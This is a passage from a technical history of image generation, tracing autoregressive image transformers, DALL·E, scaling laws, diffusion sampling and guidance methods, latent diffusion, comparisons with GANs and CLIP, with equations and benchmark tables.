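Hiding the later positions halves every figure in the last column and leaves the ratios unchanged. Describing a 256×256 image with 1,024 learned codes instead of raw colour values makes the sequence 192 times shorter and reduces the number of pairs by a factor of 192², or about 37,000. With raw colour values, storing one 16-bit weight per pair would take 77 gigabytes for a single attention head in a single layer, while the V100 cards that OpenAI used for DALL·E had 16 gigabytes each. Generation takes one draw per position, in sequence, so an image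 would need 196,608 draws with raw colour values instead of 1,024 with the codes.

The first image transformers still predicted individual pixels but compared fewer pairs of positions. *Image Transformer*, by Parmar, Vaswani and colleagues, appeared in February 2018, eight months after the original transformer paper. Five of its seven authors had worked on that paper, which helps explain the speed. The team considered full attention impractical even for 32×32 images, so they divided the sequence into blocks of 256 positions and let each block attend to only 512 positions, which reduced the number of pairs from 9.4 million to about 1.6 million. The model improved the best published likelihood on ImageNet from 3.83 to 3.77 bits per dimension. When it enlarged 8×8 images to 32×32, the results fooled human judges three times as often as those of the previous best method.

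A year later, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, looked for an attention pattern that would lose less information. They trained a 128-layer network with full attention on CIFAR-10 and examined which positions it used. In most layers, attention was concentrated on a few positions, and two layers had learned to split it between rows and columns. They built this split into their design. One attention head covers the previous $l$ positions and another covers every $l$-th position before that, with $l$ close to $\sqrt n$. Any position can then receive information from any earlier one in two steps, and the number of pairs of positions to compute grows as $n\sqrt n$ instead of $n^2$. For a 64×64 colour image, this means about 2.7 million pairs instead of 151 million.

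The Sparse Transformer set likelihood records on CIFAR-10, 64×64 ImageNet and a standard text collection, and Child and colleagues also used it to generate classical music. The row-and-column pattern fits images because related pixels lie at regular distances in the sequence. They used a different pattern for text, which lacks this regularity, because the network could fail to pass information along with the row-and-column one.

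### Image GPT

In June 2020, OpenAI tested how well a language model would work on images with almost no adjustment. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) trained the GPT-2 architecture to predict pixels. They deliberately left out convolutions, sparse attention and any encoding of rows and columns, so the network had to learn from the data that a pixel is related to the one directly above it.

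To reduce computation, "Generative Pretraining from Pixels" shrank the images to 32×32, 48×48 or 64×64 pixels. It also replaced the three colour values of each pixel with one entry from a palette of 512 colours, which cut the sequences to a third of their length. The four models had 76 million, 455 million, 1.4 billion and 6.8 billion parameters. The three smaller ones trained on ImageNet without labels, and the largest also trained on 100 million images from the web.

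The models could complete the bottom half of a picture plausibly, but Chen and colleagues scored them on recognition instead of picture quality. Their main test was the linear probe, which freezes the trained network, averages the outputs of one layer over all positions, and fits a linear classifier to the result. High accuracy means that the layer already separates the categories, even though the network was trained without labels. Layers in the middle of the network scored highest. On CIFAR-10, using the last layer instead of the best one lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, presumably because the late layers specialise in predicting the next pixel.

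| Test set | Image GPT | Best rival without labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 95.3% (SimCLR) |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8% | 80.2% (SimCLR) |
| STL-10 | 95.5% | 94.2% (AMDIM) |
| ImageNet | 72.0% | 76.5% (SimCLR) |

Chen and colleagues compared Image GPT with contrastive methods, which train a network to recognise that two altered copies came from the same photograph. Image GPT did better on the three smaller collections and worse on ImageNet, the hardest of the four, where its low resolution was a handicap. It was also much larger. The best single layer of the 6.8-billion-parameter model reached 68.7% on ImageNet, while a SimCLR model with 24 million parameters reached 69.3%. Image GPT reached 72.0% only when they combined the features of five layers.

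OpenAI estimated that training the 1.4-billion-parameter Image GPT took roughly 2,500 V100-days (days of work for one V100 card). MoCo, a contrastive model with similar performance, needed about 70. This 36-fold difference may be an underestimate, since the MoCo model in OpenAI's table scored 68.6% on ImageNet and this version of Image GPT scored at most 65.2%. OpenAI called the work a proof of concept and wrote that the amount of computing required "precludes these representations from practical real-world applications", though it thought the approach reasonable for new domains with little expert knowledge to build in.

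### Learned codes

In November 2017, *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) had introduced a different way to shorten the sequence, the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). Its encoder turns an image into codebook tokens. An autoregressive model learns to predict these tokens, and a decoder turns them back into pixels.

The encoder is hard to train because networks learn from slopes, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the error. Picking the nearest codebook entry has no useful slope, because a small change in the vector usually leaves the choice the same and occasionally makes it jump to another entry. VQ-VAE therefore skips the lookup when computing slopes and copies them from the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that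 this biases the encoder's slopes but works well anyway.

The loss has three parts. With $z$ for the encoder's vector, $e$ for the chosen codebook entry and $\hat x$ for the rebuilt image, it is

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lVert \mathrm{sg}[z]-e\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert z-\mathrm{sg}[e]\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the program to treat the quantity in brackets as a constant. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pulls each codebook entry towards the vectors assigned to it, so that, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, every entry comes to summarise a cluster of encoder outputs. The third keeps the encoder's vectors close to the entries they use, and $\beta$ sets how strongly.

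Codes also reduce how much of the autoregressive model's capacity goes to barely visible detail, because the image tokeniser discards much of that detail before the main model starts training. Ho and colleagues reduced the emphasis on such detail in diffusion by reweighting the loss.

### The first DALL·E

OpenAI announced DALL·E in January 2021 and described it the next month in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021). In the first of two training stages, an autoencoder learned to represent each 256×256 image as a 32×32 grid of tokens, with 8,192 possible values for each token. Each token stands for a patch of 8×8 pixels and carries 13 bits, so the whole image takes 1,664 bytes instead of 196,608.

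This autoencoder gets around the missing slope differently from VQ-VAE. At each grid position, the encoder scores all 8,192 entries, and early in training the decoder receives a blend of entries weighted by those scores. The program gradually shifts the blend until one entry has most of the weight. After training, it uses only the entry with the highest score.

In the second stage, a 12-billion-parameter transformer learned to predict a single stream of up to 256 text tokens followed by 1,024 image tokens. It used attention patterns from the Sparse Transformer. To generate a picture, the program supplies a caption as the start of the stream, which is the only connection between the words and the picture. The transformer continues the stream with image tokens, and the decoder turns those into pixels.

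Applying a known method to images at large scale still took new engineering. Ramesh and colleagues collected 250 million captioned images from the internet and trained for 430,000 updates on 1,024 V100 cards. They found that the hardest part was numerical precision. They stored most numbers in 16 bits to save memory, but beyond a billion parameters some of the training signals became too small for that format and were rounded to zero. The standard remedy is enough for a language model of the same size, but it failed here, so they had to track a separate scaling factor for each block of the network.

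The results were good for the time. Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL·E with DF-GAN, a leading text-to-image GAN, on captions from the COCO collection. Five people judged each pair of pictures, and the majority found DALL·E's more realistic in 90% of cases and a better match for the caption in 93%. The result is more impressive because DF-GAN had trained on COCO's captions and DALL·E had not. However, each DALL·E picture was the best of 512 candidates, chosen by a separate network that scores how well an image fits a caption. Generating the candidates for one picture took more than half a million token predictions, although most of the benefit of choosing among candidates came from the first 32.

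DALL·E's FID result was more modest, within two points of the best earlier system on COCO. Much of this was due to detail lost in the autoencoder, which could smear the texture of a cat's fur or the writing on a shop front. Improving the transformer could not restore that detail. When Ramesh and colleagues slightly blurred both the real and the generated images, DALL·E came out ahead by about six points. On a collection of bird photographs, where fine markings distinguish the species, it was nearly 40 points behind.

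It could also combine ideas in ways that earlier systems could not, such as a hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, though it sometimes drew sweaters on both animals. It lost its lead before the end of 2021, when human judges preferred pictures from GLIDE, a diffusion model from the same company.

### Scaling laws for images, video and text

Three months before DALL·E, another OpenAI group measured how predictably this kind of model improves with size. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers of many sizes on images, video, mathematics problems and pairs of images and captions. In each case the loss followed the same formula:

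$$L(x)=L_\infty+\Big(\frac{x_0}{x}\Big)^{\alpha} .$$

Here $x$ is either the number of parameters or the amount of training compute, and $x_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each kind of data. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which scaling would not remove because the data are partly random. The second term is the gap between the model's loss and that of a perfect model. A larger $\alpha$ means the gap shrinks faster as $x$ grows.

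They also fitted the best model size for a given compute budget $C$, which followed $N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{b}$.

| Data | $\alpha$ for model size | $\alpha$ for compute | Optimal-size exponent $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Images, 64×64 as 32×32 codes | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
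| Video, 16 frames in codes | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The first two columns vary a good deal. Pixel models improve more slowly on larger images, with ten times the compute removing 35% of the gap at 8×8 but only 21% at 32×32. The language figures are not comparable with the others, although language appears to improve slowest of all, because its exponents describe the whole loss instead of the gap. Henighan and colleagues took these figures from earlier work and could not estimate an irreducible loss for text.

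The last column is much more uniform. An exponent of about 0.7 means that, with ten times more compute, the model should be five times larger and trained on only twice as much data. The same rule seemed to hold for sentences, photographs and video, which was the strongest evidence yet that practice from language modelling would carry over. But some settings differed. The best image models were about ten times narrower relative to their depth than the best language models.

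The formula can also be used to forecast the model size and compute needed to approach a perfect model. At 8×8 pixels, a model with a billion parameters comes within a few nats per image of perfect (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Extending the published fits, a model would need roughly 8 trillion parameters to reach the same gap at 16×16 and about $10^{24}$ at 32×32. The paper estimates that coming within one nat per image would take 1,900 petaflop-days at 8×8 (a petaflop-day is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations per second), about half of what GPT-3 needed. The estimate rises to $1.7\times10^{10}$ petaflop-days at 16×16 and $2.7\times10^{26}$ at 32×32. Henighan and colleagues forecast about $10^{13}$ parameters for the last frame of a short video, converted to codes.

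Such long extrapolations are unreliable, since a small error in an exponent changes the result by orders of magnitude. They also estimate what a perfect model would require, which is a stricter standard than making good pictures. Henighan and colleagues did not expect practical uses to require a perfect model, and DALL·E soon made recognisable 256×256 images with 12 billion parameters. The forecasts do show that modelling every pixel faithfully would take a great deal of computation.

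### How later work revised the rule

The rule for dividing compute between model size and data turned out to be wrong for language. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) used more than 400 training runs and concluded that both should grow at the same rate, so ten times more compute calls for about three times more of each. It tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

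*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind the new rule. Suppose the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$ as

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

and compute is proportional to $N\times D$. Minimising the loss for a fixed budget gives $N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. In practice $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, so the exponent is close to 0.5 and the best ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter.

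The older exponent came largely from how researchers set up their experiments and from their counting methods. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the difference to leaving the embedding layers, which convert tokens into vectors, out of the parameter count. This omission matters most for small models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the older result by copying the original training schedule and counting method.

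For images the correction took longer. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement for pixels with the newer method and got an exponent of 0.55 at 32×32, where Henighan and colleagues had 0.65. They attribute the difference to the earlier use of unfinished long runs in place of complete short ones. When they judged models by the quality of completed pictures instead of the loss, the exponent was 0.49. The exponents for text and images therefore still roughly agreed after the revision, at a lower value, but only at this resolution. At 64×64, the best strategy shifted towards larger models. Pixels also need far more data per parameter than text does, at more than 400 tokens per parameter, probably because a single pixel carries so little meaning.

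### A fast transfer that stayed expensive

The first image model to use the transformer came eight months after the transformer itself. Image GPT came about 16 months after GPT-2, and DALL·E eight months after GPT-3. Applying next-token prediction to images did not require a new kind of mathematics, as diffusion did, because any file is already a sequence of bytes. The pixel models immediately overtook their rivals on likelihood. The first competitive result on picture quality was arguably DALL·E, five years after the first PixelRNN, and it depended on predicting codes instead of pixels.

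Predicting raw pixels is still an inefficient use of compute. Yan and colleagues estimate that next-pixel prediction would need about $10^{24}$ operations to reach 80% on ImageNet, roughly three times the training compute of GPT-3. Large laboratories have that much compute, but MAE, an established method, achieves comparable accuracy with about 2,000 times less. Yan and colleagues expect next-pixel prediction to become feasible within five years as training compute grows. Their estimate extrapolates to almost 3,000 times the compute of their largest run, and they tested no image larger than 64×64.

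## 2020 to 2021: faster sampling and guidance take diffusion past GANs

In mid-2020 diffusion models were level with GANs on 32×32 images, behind them at 256×256, and far slower at any size. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) reported that, on one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card, the model of Ho and colleagues took about 20 hours to generate 50,000 images at 32×32, while a GAN took less than a minute. Generating the same number at 256×256 would have taken the diffusion model nearly 1,000 hours. By the end of 2021 researchers had cut the number of steps, improved the network, found a way to trade variety for quality, and moved the process into a compressed space.

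### Skipping steps

The method in that paper, DDIM, takes a network that has already been through the 2020 training and changes only how the program samples from it. (The first author is Jiaming Song, a Stanford colleague of the Yang Song who worked on score matching.) The training loss allows this. A training example depends on the clean image, the noise and the noise level, but not on the path that led to that noise level. Many different noising processes pass through the same levels, so one trained network serves all of them, including one whose reverse involves no randomness. To go from step $t$ to any earlier step $s$, DDIM computes

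$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad x_s=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The program estimates the clean image, then adds back the estimated noise in the smaller amount required at step $s$. The light pixel from the earlier example stood at −0.26 on step 500, where the network estimated its noise as −0.4 and its clean value as 0.46. At step 400, $\bar\alpha$ is about 0.195, so the pixel moves to 0.44 × 0.46 − 0.90 × 0.4 = −0.16 in a single jump. The original sampler would have run the network 100 times to get from step 500 to step 400.

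The table gives FID on CIFAR-10 (lower is better) for one trained network and two samplers.

| Steps | DDIM | Original sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.36 | 367.43 |
| 20 | 6.84 | 133.37 |
| 50 | 4.67 | 32.72 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 9.99 |
| 1,000 | 4.04 | 3.17 |

The comparison slightly overstates DDIM's advantage. A version of the old sampler that adds less noise at each step degrades less as steps are cut, scoring 41.07 at 10 steps and 5.78 at 100, though DDIM still beats it at every number of steps tested. The original sampler remains the best when all 1,000 steps are used. The paper reports a speed-up of 10 to 50 times for pictures of comparable quality.

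### Learned variances and a gentler schedule

Two OpenAI researchers, Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, went back to something that had failed in 2020, which was to let the network learn the variance of each reverse step. They noticed that the reasonable values lie in a very narrow range, between $\beta_t$ and a slightly smaller number $\tilde\beta_t=\beta_t(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. Their network therefore outputs only a blending weight $v$:

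$$\sigma_t^2=\exp\big(v\log\beta_t+(1-v)\log\tilde\beta_t\big).$$

The simplified loss doesn't contain the variance, so it cannot train $v$, the network output that sets the variance. "Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" therefore added the full variational bound to the loss with a weight of 0.001, and prevented it from influencing the noise estimates. The variance formula adjusts automatically when the sampler skips steps. A network trained with 4,000 steps came close to its best FID with 100 sampling steps and made good images with about 50. Below 50 steps, DDIM was better.

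Their second change concerned the noise schedule. With the straight-line schedule of 2020, small images turn into nearly pure noise well before the end of the chain, and generation could skip up to a fifth of its steps with little effect on FID. They replaced it with

$$\bar\alpha_t=\frac{f(t)}{f(0)},\qquad f(t)=\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{t/T+0.008}{1.008}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\Big).$$

The cosine schedule leaves 49% of the signal variance halfway through the noising process, compared with 8% under the old schedule. It improved FID from 31.3 to 27.0 on ImageNet at 64×64, but slightly worsened it on CIFAR-10, from 2.90 to 3.05.

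When Nichol and Dhariwal trained directly on the variational bound, their model reached a likelihood of 2.94 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. This beat the 3.00 that van den Oord and colleagues had reported in 2016, but not the Sparse Transformer's 2.80, and FID worsened to 11.47. Following a practice from language modelling, they also trained models of four sizes to measure how quality changes with compute. FID fell roughly as a power law, which suggested that larger diffusion models would be worth the extra compute.

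### Noise in continuous time

In November 2020 Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, had asked what happens when the steps become infinitely small. The noising process then obeys a stochastic differential equation,

$$dx=f(x,t)\,dt+g(t)\,dw,$$

where $f$ is a steady drift, $dw$ is a tiny random jolt and $g$ sets its strength. With $f=-\tfrac12\beta(t)x$ and $g=\sqrt{\beta(t)}$ this is the process of Ho and colleagues, which shrinks the image as it adds noise. With $f=0$ and growing jolts it is the process that Song and Ermon had used. A theorem from 1982 gives the reverse of any such process, and the only unknown in it is the score, which both groups had already taught their networks to estimate.

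The same scores also define an ordinary differential equation, with no random term:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x,t)-\tfrac12\,g(t)^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x).$$

Individual images follow different paths under the two equations, but at every moment the whole population of images has the same distribution. Sampling with the deterministic equation is a standard numerical problem. A solver takes large steps where the path is nearly straight and small steps where it bends, and by accepting a larger numerical error, Song and colleagues cut the number of network runs by over 90% without visible harm to the images. The DDIM paper shows that its sampler follows a special case of this equation. The equation also gives an exact likelihood, where earlier diffusion models gave only a bound. *Speed-accuracy relations for diffusion models* (2024) notes that the deterministic equation is now commonly used instead of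 the random one because it is faster and more accurate.

The best FID in the 2020 paper, 2.20 on CIFAR-10, still came from a deeper network and a slow sampler that corrects each step with extra Langevin updates. StyleGAN2 with ADA, which had improved slightly since its first version, scored 2.92 without class labels and 2.42 with them. Diffusion therefore overtook GANs on small photographs in November 2020, five months after matching them.

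### Classifier guidance and the ImageNet result

CIFAR-10 has ten categories and tiny pictures. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, BigGAN-deep, a GAN from 2018, was well ahead of diffusion models. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (May 2021), Dhariwal and Nichol proposed that the gap existed because GAN researchers had spent years refining their networks and because GANs could trade diversity for quality.

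They first tuned the U-Net. They used more attention heads, applied attention at three resolutions instead of one, and took the blocks that shrink and enlarge the image from BigGAN. These changes, including the one borrowed from a GAN, helped diffusion overtake GANs by lowering FID at 128×128 from 13.21 to 10.21. In a separate test, a layer that lets the time step and class label rescale the network's internal values lowered FID by two points. They settled on 64 channels per attention head because it trained fastest, and noted that this also matched modern transformers.

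The second reason took more invention. A GAN user can draw the random input from a narrower range, which gives more typical and cleaner pictures. The obvious equivalent for diffusion, less noise during sampling, gives blurry ones. Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier instead. By Bayes' rule the probability of an image $x$ given a label $y$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and taking slopes of logarithms turns the product into a sum:

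$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x).$$

To steer a diffusion model toward a chosen label, Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy images and computed which pixel changes would raise the probability it assigned to that label. Each sampling step then combines the diffusion model's own prediction with a shift in that direction.

Multiplying the classifier's term by a scale $s$ has the same effect as raising $p(y\mid x)$ to the power $s$. Suppose the classifier gives one candidate image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5. At $s=1$, guidance favours the first image by a factor of 1.8, and at $s=10$ by about 360. At the higher scale, sampling therefore produces almost no ambiguous or unusual images.

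Two further scores show the exchange. Precision is the share of generated images that fall close to real ones, measured in the features of a trained network, and recall is the share of real images that fall close to generated ones. Higher is better for both. These are the results on ImageNet at 256×256 for a model that already receives the class label:

| Classifier scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
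|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

FID rewards both quality and variety, so it is best at an intermediate guidance strength. The comparison with BigGAN-deep shows how much of the result depended on guidance. The table gives FID at each resolution.

| Resolution | BigGAN-deep | Diffusion, no guidance | With guidance | Guidance and upsampling |
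|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 4.06 | 2.07 | – | – |
| 128×128 | 6.02 | 5.91 | 2.97 | – |
| 256×256 | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 | 3.94 |
| 512×512 | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 | 3.85 |

In the last column, one diffusion model makes a small picture and a second enlarges it. Without guidance, diffusion won easily at 64×64, barely at 128×128, and lost badly at the two larger sizes. With guidance, its margin at 128×128 is smaller against LOGAN, a GAN with a published FID of 3.36. On photographs of bedrooms, horses and cats, which had no labels to use for guidance, the improved network alone beat StyleGAN and StyleGAN2.

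On ImageNet, these scores took 250 sampling steps per image, while a GAN needs one pass. With 25 DDIM steps, the guided model still beat BigGAN-deep at 256×256, with a score of 5.44, and roughly tied with it at 128×128 and 512×512.

### Guidance without a classifier

FID uses the features of an image classifier, and classifier guidance pushes samples towards images that a classifier scores highly. The improvement in FID could therefore come partly from images that fool both classifiers, not from better images. Ho and Salimans (2022) raised this concern in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* and tested it by removing the classifier from guidance. They had presented a short version at a workshop in 2021.

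Bayes' rule can also run the other way. If $p(x\mid c)$ is the probability of an image given a condition $c$, such as a label or a prompt, then $p(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$. A diffusion model that knows both quantities contains a classifier already, and the slope of that classifier is the difference between two scores:

$$\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla_x\log p(x).$$

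In terms of noise estimates, which are rescaled scores with the opposite sign, guidance by this implicit classifier with weight $w$ gives

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_c-w\,\epsilon_\varnothing=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing),\qquad s=1+w,$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the network's estimate with the condition and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ its estimate without.

If the network predicts noise of 0.2 for one pixel without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a sampler with a guidance weight of 7.5 uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95. Guidance multiplies the prompt's 0.1 change by 7.5, which takes the estimate well beyond either prediction. This weight is $s$ in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), where 1 means no extra guidance and 0 ignores the prompt. Ho and Salimans use $w$, which is $s − 1$, so the same result needs a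 $w$ of 6.5, and entering 7.5 in their formula would give 1.05.

One network provides both estimates. During training, the program deletes the condition from a random 10% or 20% of the examples, so the network also learns to work without it. Deleting it from half of them gave worse results. Adding this deletion step takes one changed line of code, whereas classifier guidance needs a fixed list of classes and a second network trained on noisy images. The condition can be a caption instead of a label, so the method suited text prompts.

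On ImageNet at 128×128, classifier-free guidance reached its best FID of 2.43 with $s=1.3$ and 256 steps, compared with 2.97 for classifier guidance. Stronger guidance raised the Inception Score but worsened FID, the same trade-off as before, and very strong guidance produced oversaturated colours. Because the method uses no classifier, the gains from guidance cannot all have come from fooling one. Each step runs the network twice, so 128 steps take about as much computation as classifier guidance. With that many steps, FID was 3.04, slightly worse than classifier guidance.

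The derivation assumes exact scores, but the difference between two imperfect network outputs need not be the slope of any classifier. *Generative Models* offers a reason the method works so well anyway. A classifier can label an image correctly using only a small part of it, while a model of $p(x\mid c)$ has to account for the whole image.

### Latent diffusion

All of these models worked on raw pixels and needed a lot of compute. The largest ImageNet model at 256×256, with its classifier, took 962 V100-days to train. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (December 2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues separated two tasks that a pixel model does at once, reproducing fine texture and determining what the picture contains. They used an autoencoder for the texture and ran diffusion only on its compressed output, called the latent space.

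The autoencoder is trained first, and several diffusion models can share it. Its encoder turns a 256×256 colour image, which is 196,608 numbers, into a grid of 64×64 positions with three numbers each (16 times fewer numbers) or 32×32 positions with four each (48 times fewer). The diffusion model learns to remove noise from these grids as it would from small images. To generate a picture, the program starts from a noisy grid, removes the noise over many steps, and then runs the decoder once.

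Rombach and colleagues used FID to compare their autoencoders' reconstructions with those of DALL·E's, which stored an image as a 32×32 grid with one token at each position. DALL·E's scored 32.01, while theirs scored 0.90 with a grid of the same size and 0.27 with the finer one. An autoregressive transformer needs heavy compression to keep its sequence short, but a U-Net can handle larger grids. They also trained diffusion models at six levels of compression for the same number of steps. With little or no compression, training was slow, and after two million steps the model trained directly on pixels was 38 FID points behind the one using 32×32 grids. Shrinking each side by a factor of 32 lost too much information, and quality stopped improving early.

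The best ImageNet model in the latent diffusion paper, from a revision of April 2022, took 271 V100-days to train and reached an FID of 3.60, against 962 days and 4.59 for Dhariwal and Nichol's pixel model with classifier guidance. It also generated images nearly six times as fast. The saving in training compute was much smaller against Dhariwal and Nichol's two-stage version, which makes a small image and enlarges it. That version reached 3.94 with 359 days, while latent diffusion took 300 days including the autoencoder, about a sixth less. Latent diffusion saved compute by working at low resolution, as the two-stage pixel models also did.

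The paper reports FID scores at guidance weights of 1.5 or less, but its showcase of pictures from written prompts uses a weight of 10. People's taste in images had already diverged from what FID measures.

### Whether GANs lost on merit

Diffusion's lead over GANs at 256×256 is hard to explain by training compute. The guided diffusion model did use more, at 962 V100-days against an estimated 128 to 256 for BigGAN-deep. But Dhariwal and Nichol also tested versions trained with less compute. A two-stage model that took about 126 V100-days had an FID of 4.93, against 6.95 for the GAN. At 128×128, a diffusion model that took 63 V100-days had an FID of 5.67, against 6.02 for a GAN that took 64 to 128. The GAN compute figures are conversions from rough estimates, so the small lead at 128×128 means little.

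Diffusion's lead over GANs was also narrower than the paper's title implies. GANs kept improving on collections with a single kind of subject. Rombach and colleagues list ProjectedGAN with an FID of 1.52 on bedrooms, against 1.90 for Dhariwal and Nichol's model, and 3.08 on faces, against 4.98 for latent diffusion. On ImageNet, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found StyleGAN-XL comparable to the diffusion transformer DiT, although the GAN was faster and had 166 million parameters to DiT's 675 million. That result should be read with caution, because Vashist and colleagues found that the same GAN looked much worse when newer image features replaced those used in FID.

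Later work tested the objection more directly and showed that GANs had not reached their limit when most researchers left them. In 2023 Kang, Zhu and colleagues built GigaGAN, a text-to-image GAN with a billion parameters that generates a 512×512 image in 0.13 seconds. In 2024 Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues presented R3GAN, which replaced most of the special tricks of GAN training with a more stable loss and a modern network. It outperformed StyleGAN2 on several standard image datasets.

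Defenders of diffusion respond that it trains more stably. A diffusion network solves a regression problem whose targets never change, so the main obstacle to a larger model is its cost. In a GAN, each network's target changes as the other learns, and Dhariwal and Nichol describe GANs as prone to collapse without carefully chosen settings. The GigaGAN team found that simply enlarging StyleGAN made training unstable and had to redesign it, which partly confirms the argument.

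Diffusion models also covered the data better. At 256×256, the guided diffusion model had a recall of 0.52 against BigGAN-deep's 0.28, so the GAN missed many more kinds of real image. BigGAN-deep was still slightly ahead when images were judged one at a time, with a precision of 0.87 against 0.82. ProjectedGAN's recall on bedrooms was also low, at 0.34 against 0.51 for a diffusion model, but on faces it was close to latent diffusion's, at 0.46 against 0.50. Coverage matters most when the data are diverse, as they are for a system that has to draw anything a user types. Strong guidance removes much of this advantage. At a classifier scale of 10, the guided diffusion model's recall was 0.32, hardly better than BigGAN-deep's.

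By mid-2021, diffusion had an advantage on diverse images that extra compute does not explain, though GANs remained faster. Nobody compared the two methods with equal engineering effort on both. GAN training remained part of the winning method, in which Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder against a discriminator to keep its reconstructions sharp.

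## 2021 to 2024: what language models contributed to text-to-image diffusion

The diffusion models that beat GANs on ImageNet in 2021 took one of a thousand labels as input. To draw whatever a user typed, a model needed a text encoder, a network that turns a sentence into numbers the denoising network can use. Language researchers had been building text encoders for years. Between 2021 and 2024, image researchers borrowed these encoders, and then language modelling's data collection methods, transformer architecture and scaling laws. The evidence that each one helped is much stronger for some than for others.

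### CLIP matches pictures with captions

By 2021, language models that learned from raw web text had overtaken those that depended on hand-labelled examples, while computer vision still relied on labelled collections such as ImageNet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) applied the raw-text approach to images in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They gathered 400 million captioned images from the internet by searching for 500,000 words and phrases and keeping at most 20,000 images for each. The captions contain about as many words in total as GPT-2's training text.

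Before settling on CLIP's method, OpenAI's researchers trained a transformer to predict each picture's caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes a third as fast as a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. Exact wording is hard to predict because many different texts can accompany the same picture. Training a model to match captions to pictures, as CLIP does, was four times more efficient than the simpler model.

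The resulting system, CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each outputs a vector of the same length. Training takes $N$ pairs at a time and compares every image with every caption. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$ (1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles), the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

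The first term rewards picking the right caption for an image, and the second rewards picking the right image for a caption. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities, and it is learned along with the network's other parameters. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with each of two other captions. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the right caption gets a probability of 0.68. At 0.01, the lowest value allowed, it gets 0.9999. In practice $N$ was 32,768, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions as well as the right one.

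CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. It cannot generate images, but it gave image researchers a ready-made text encoder and a way to score how well an image matches a prompt. The text encoder follows GPT-2's design, but Radford and colleagues trained it from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model.

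### GLIDE against the first DALL·E

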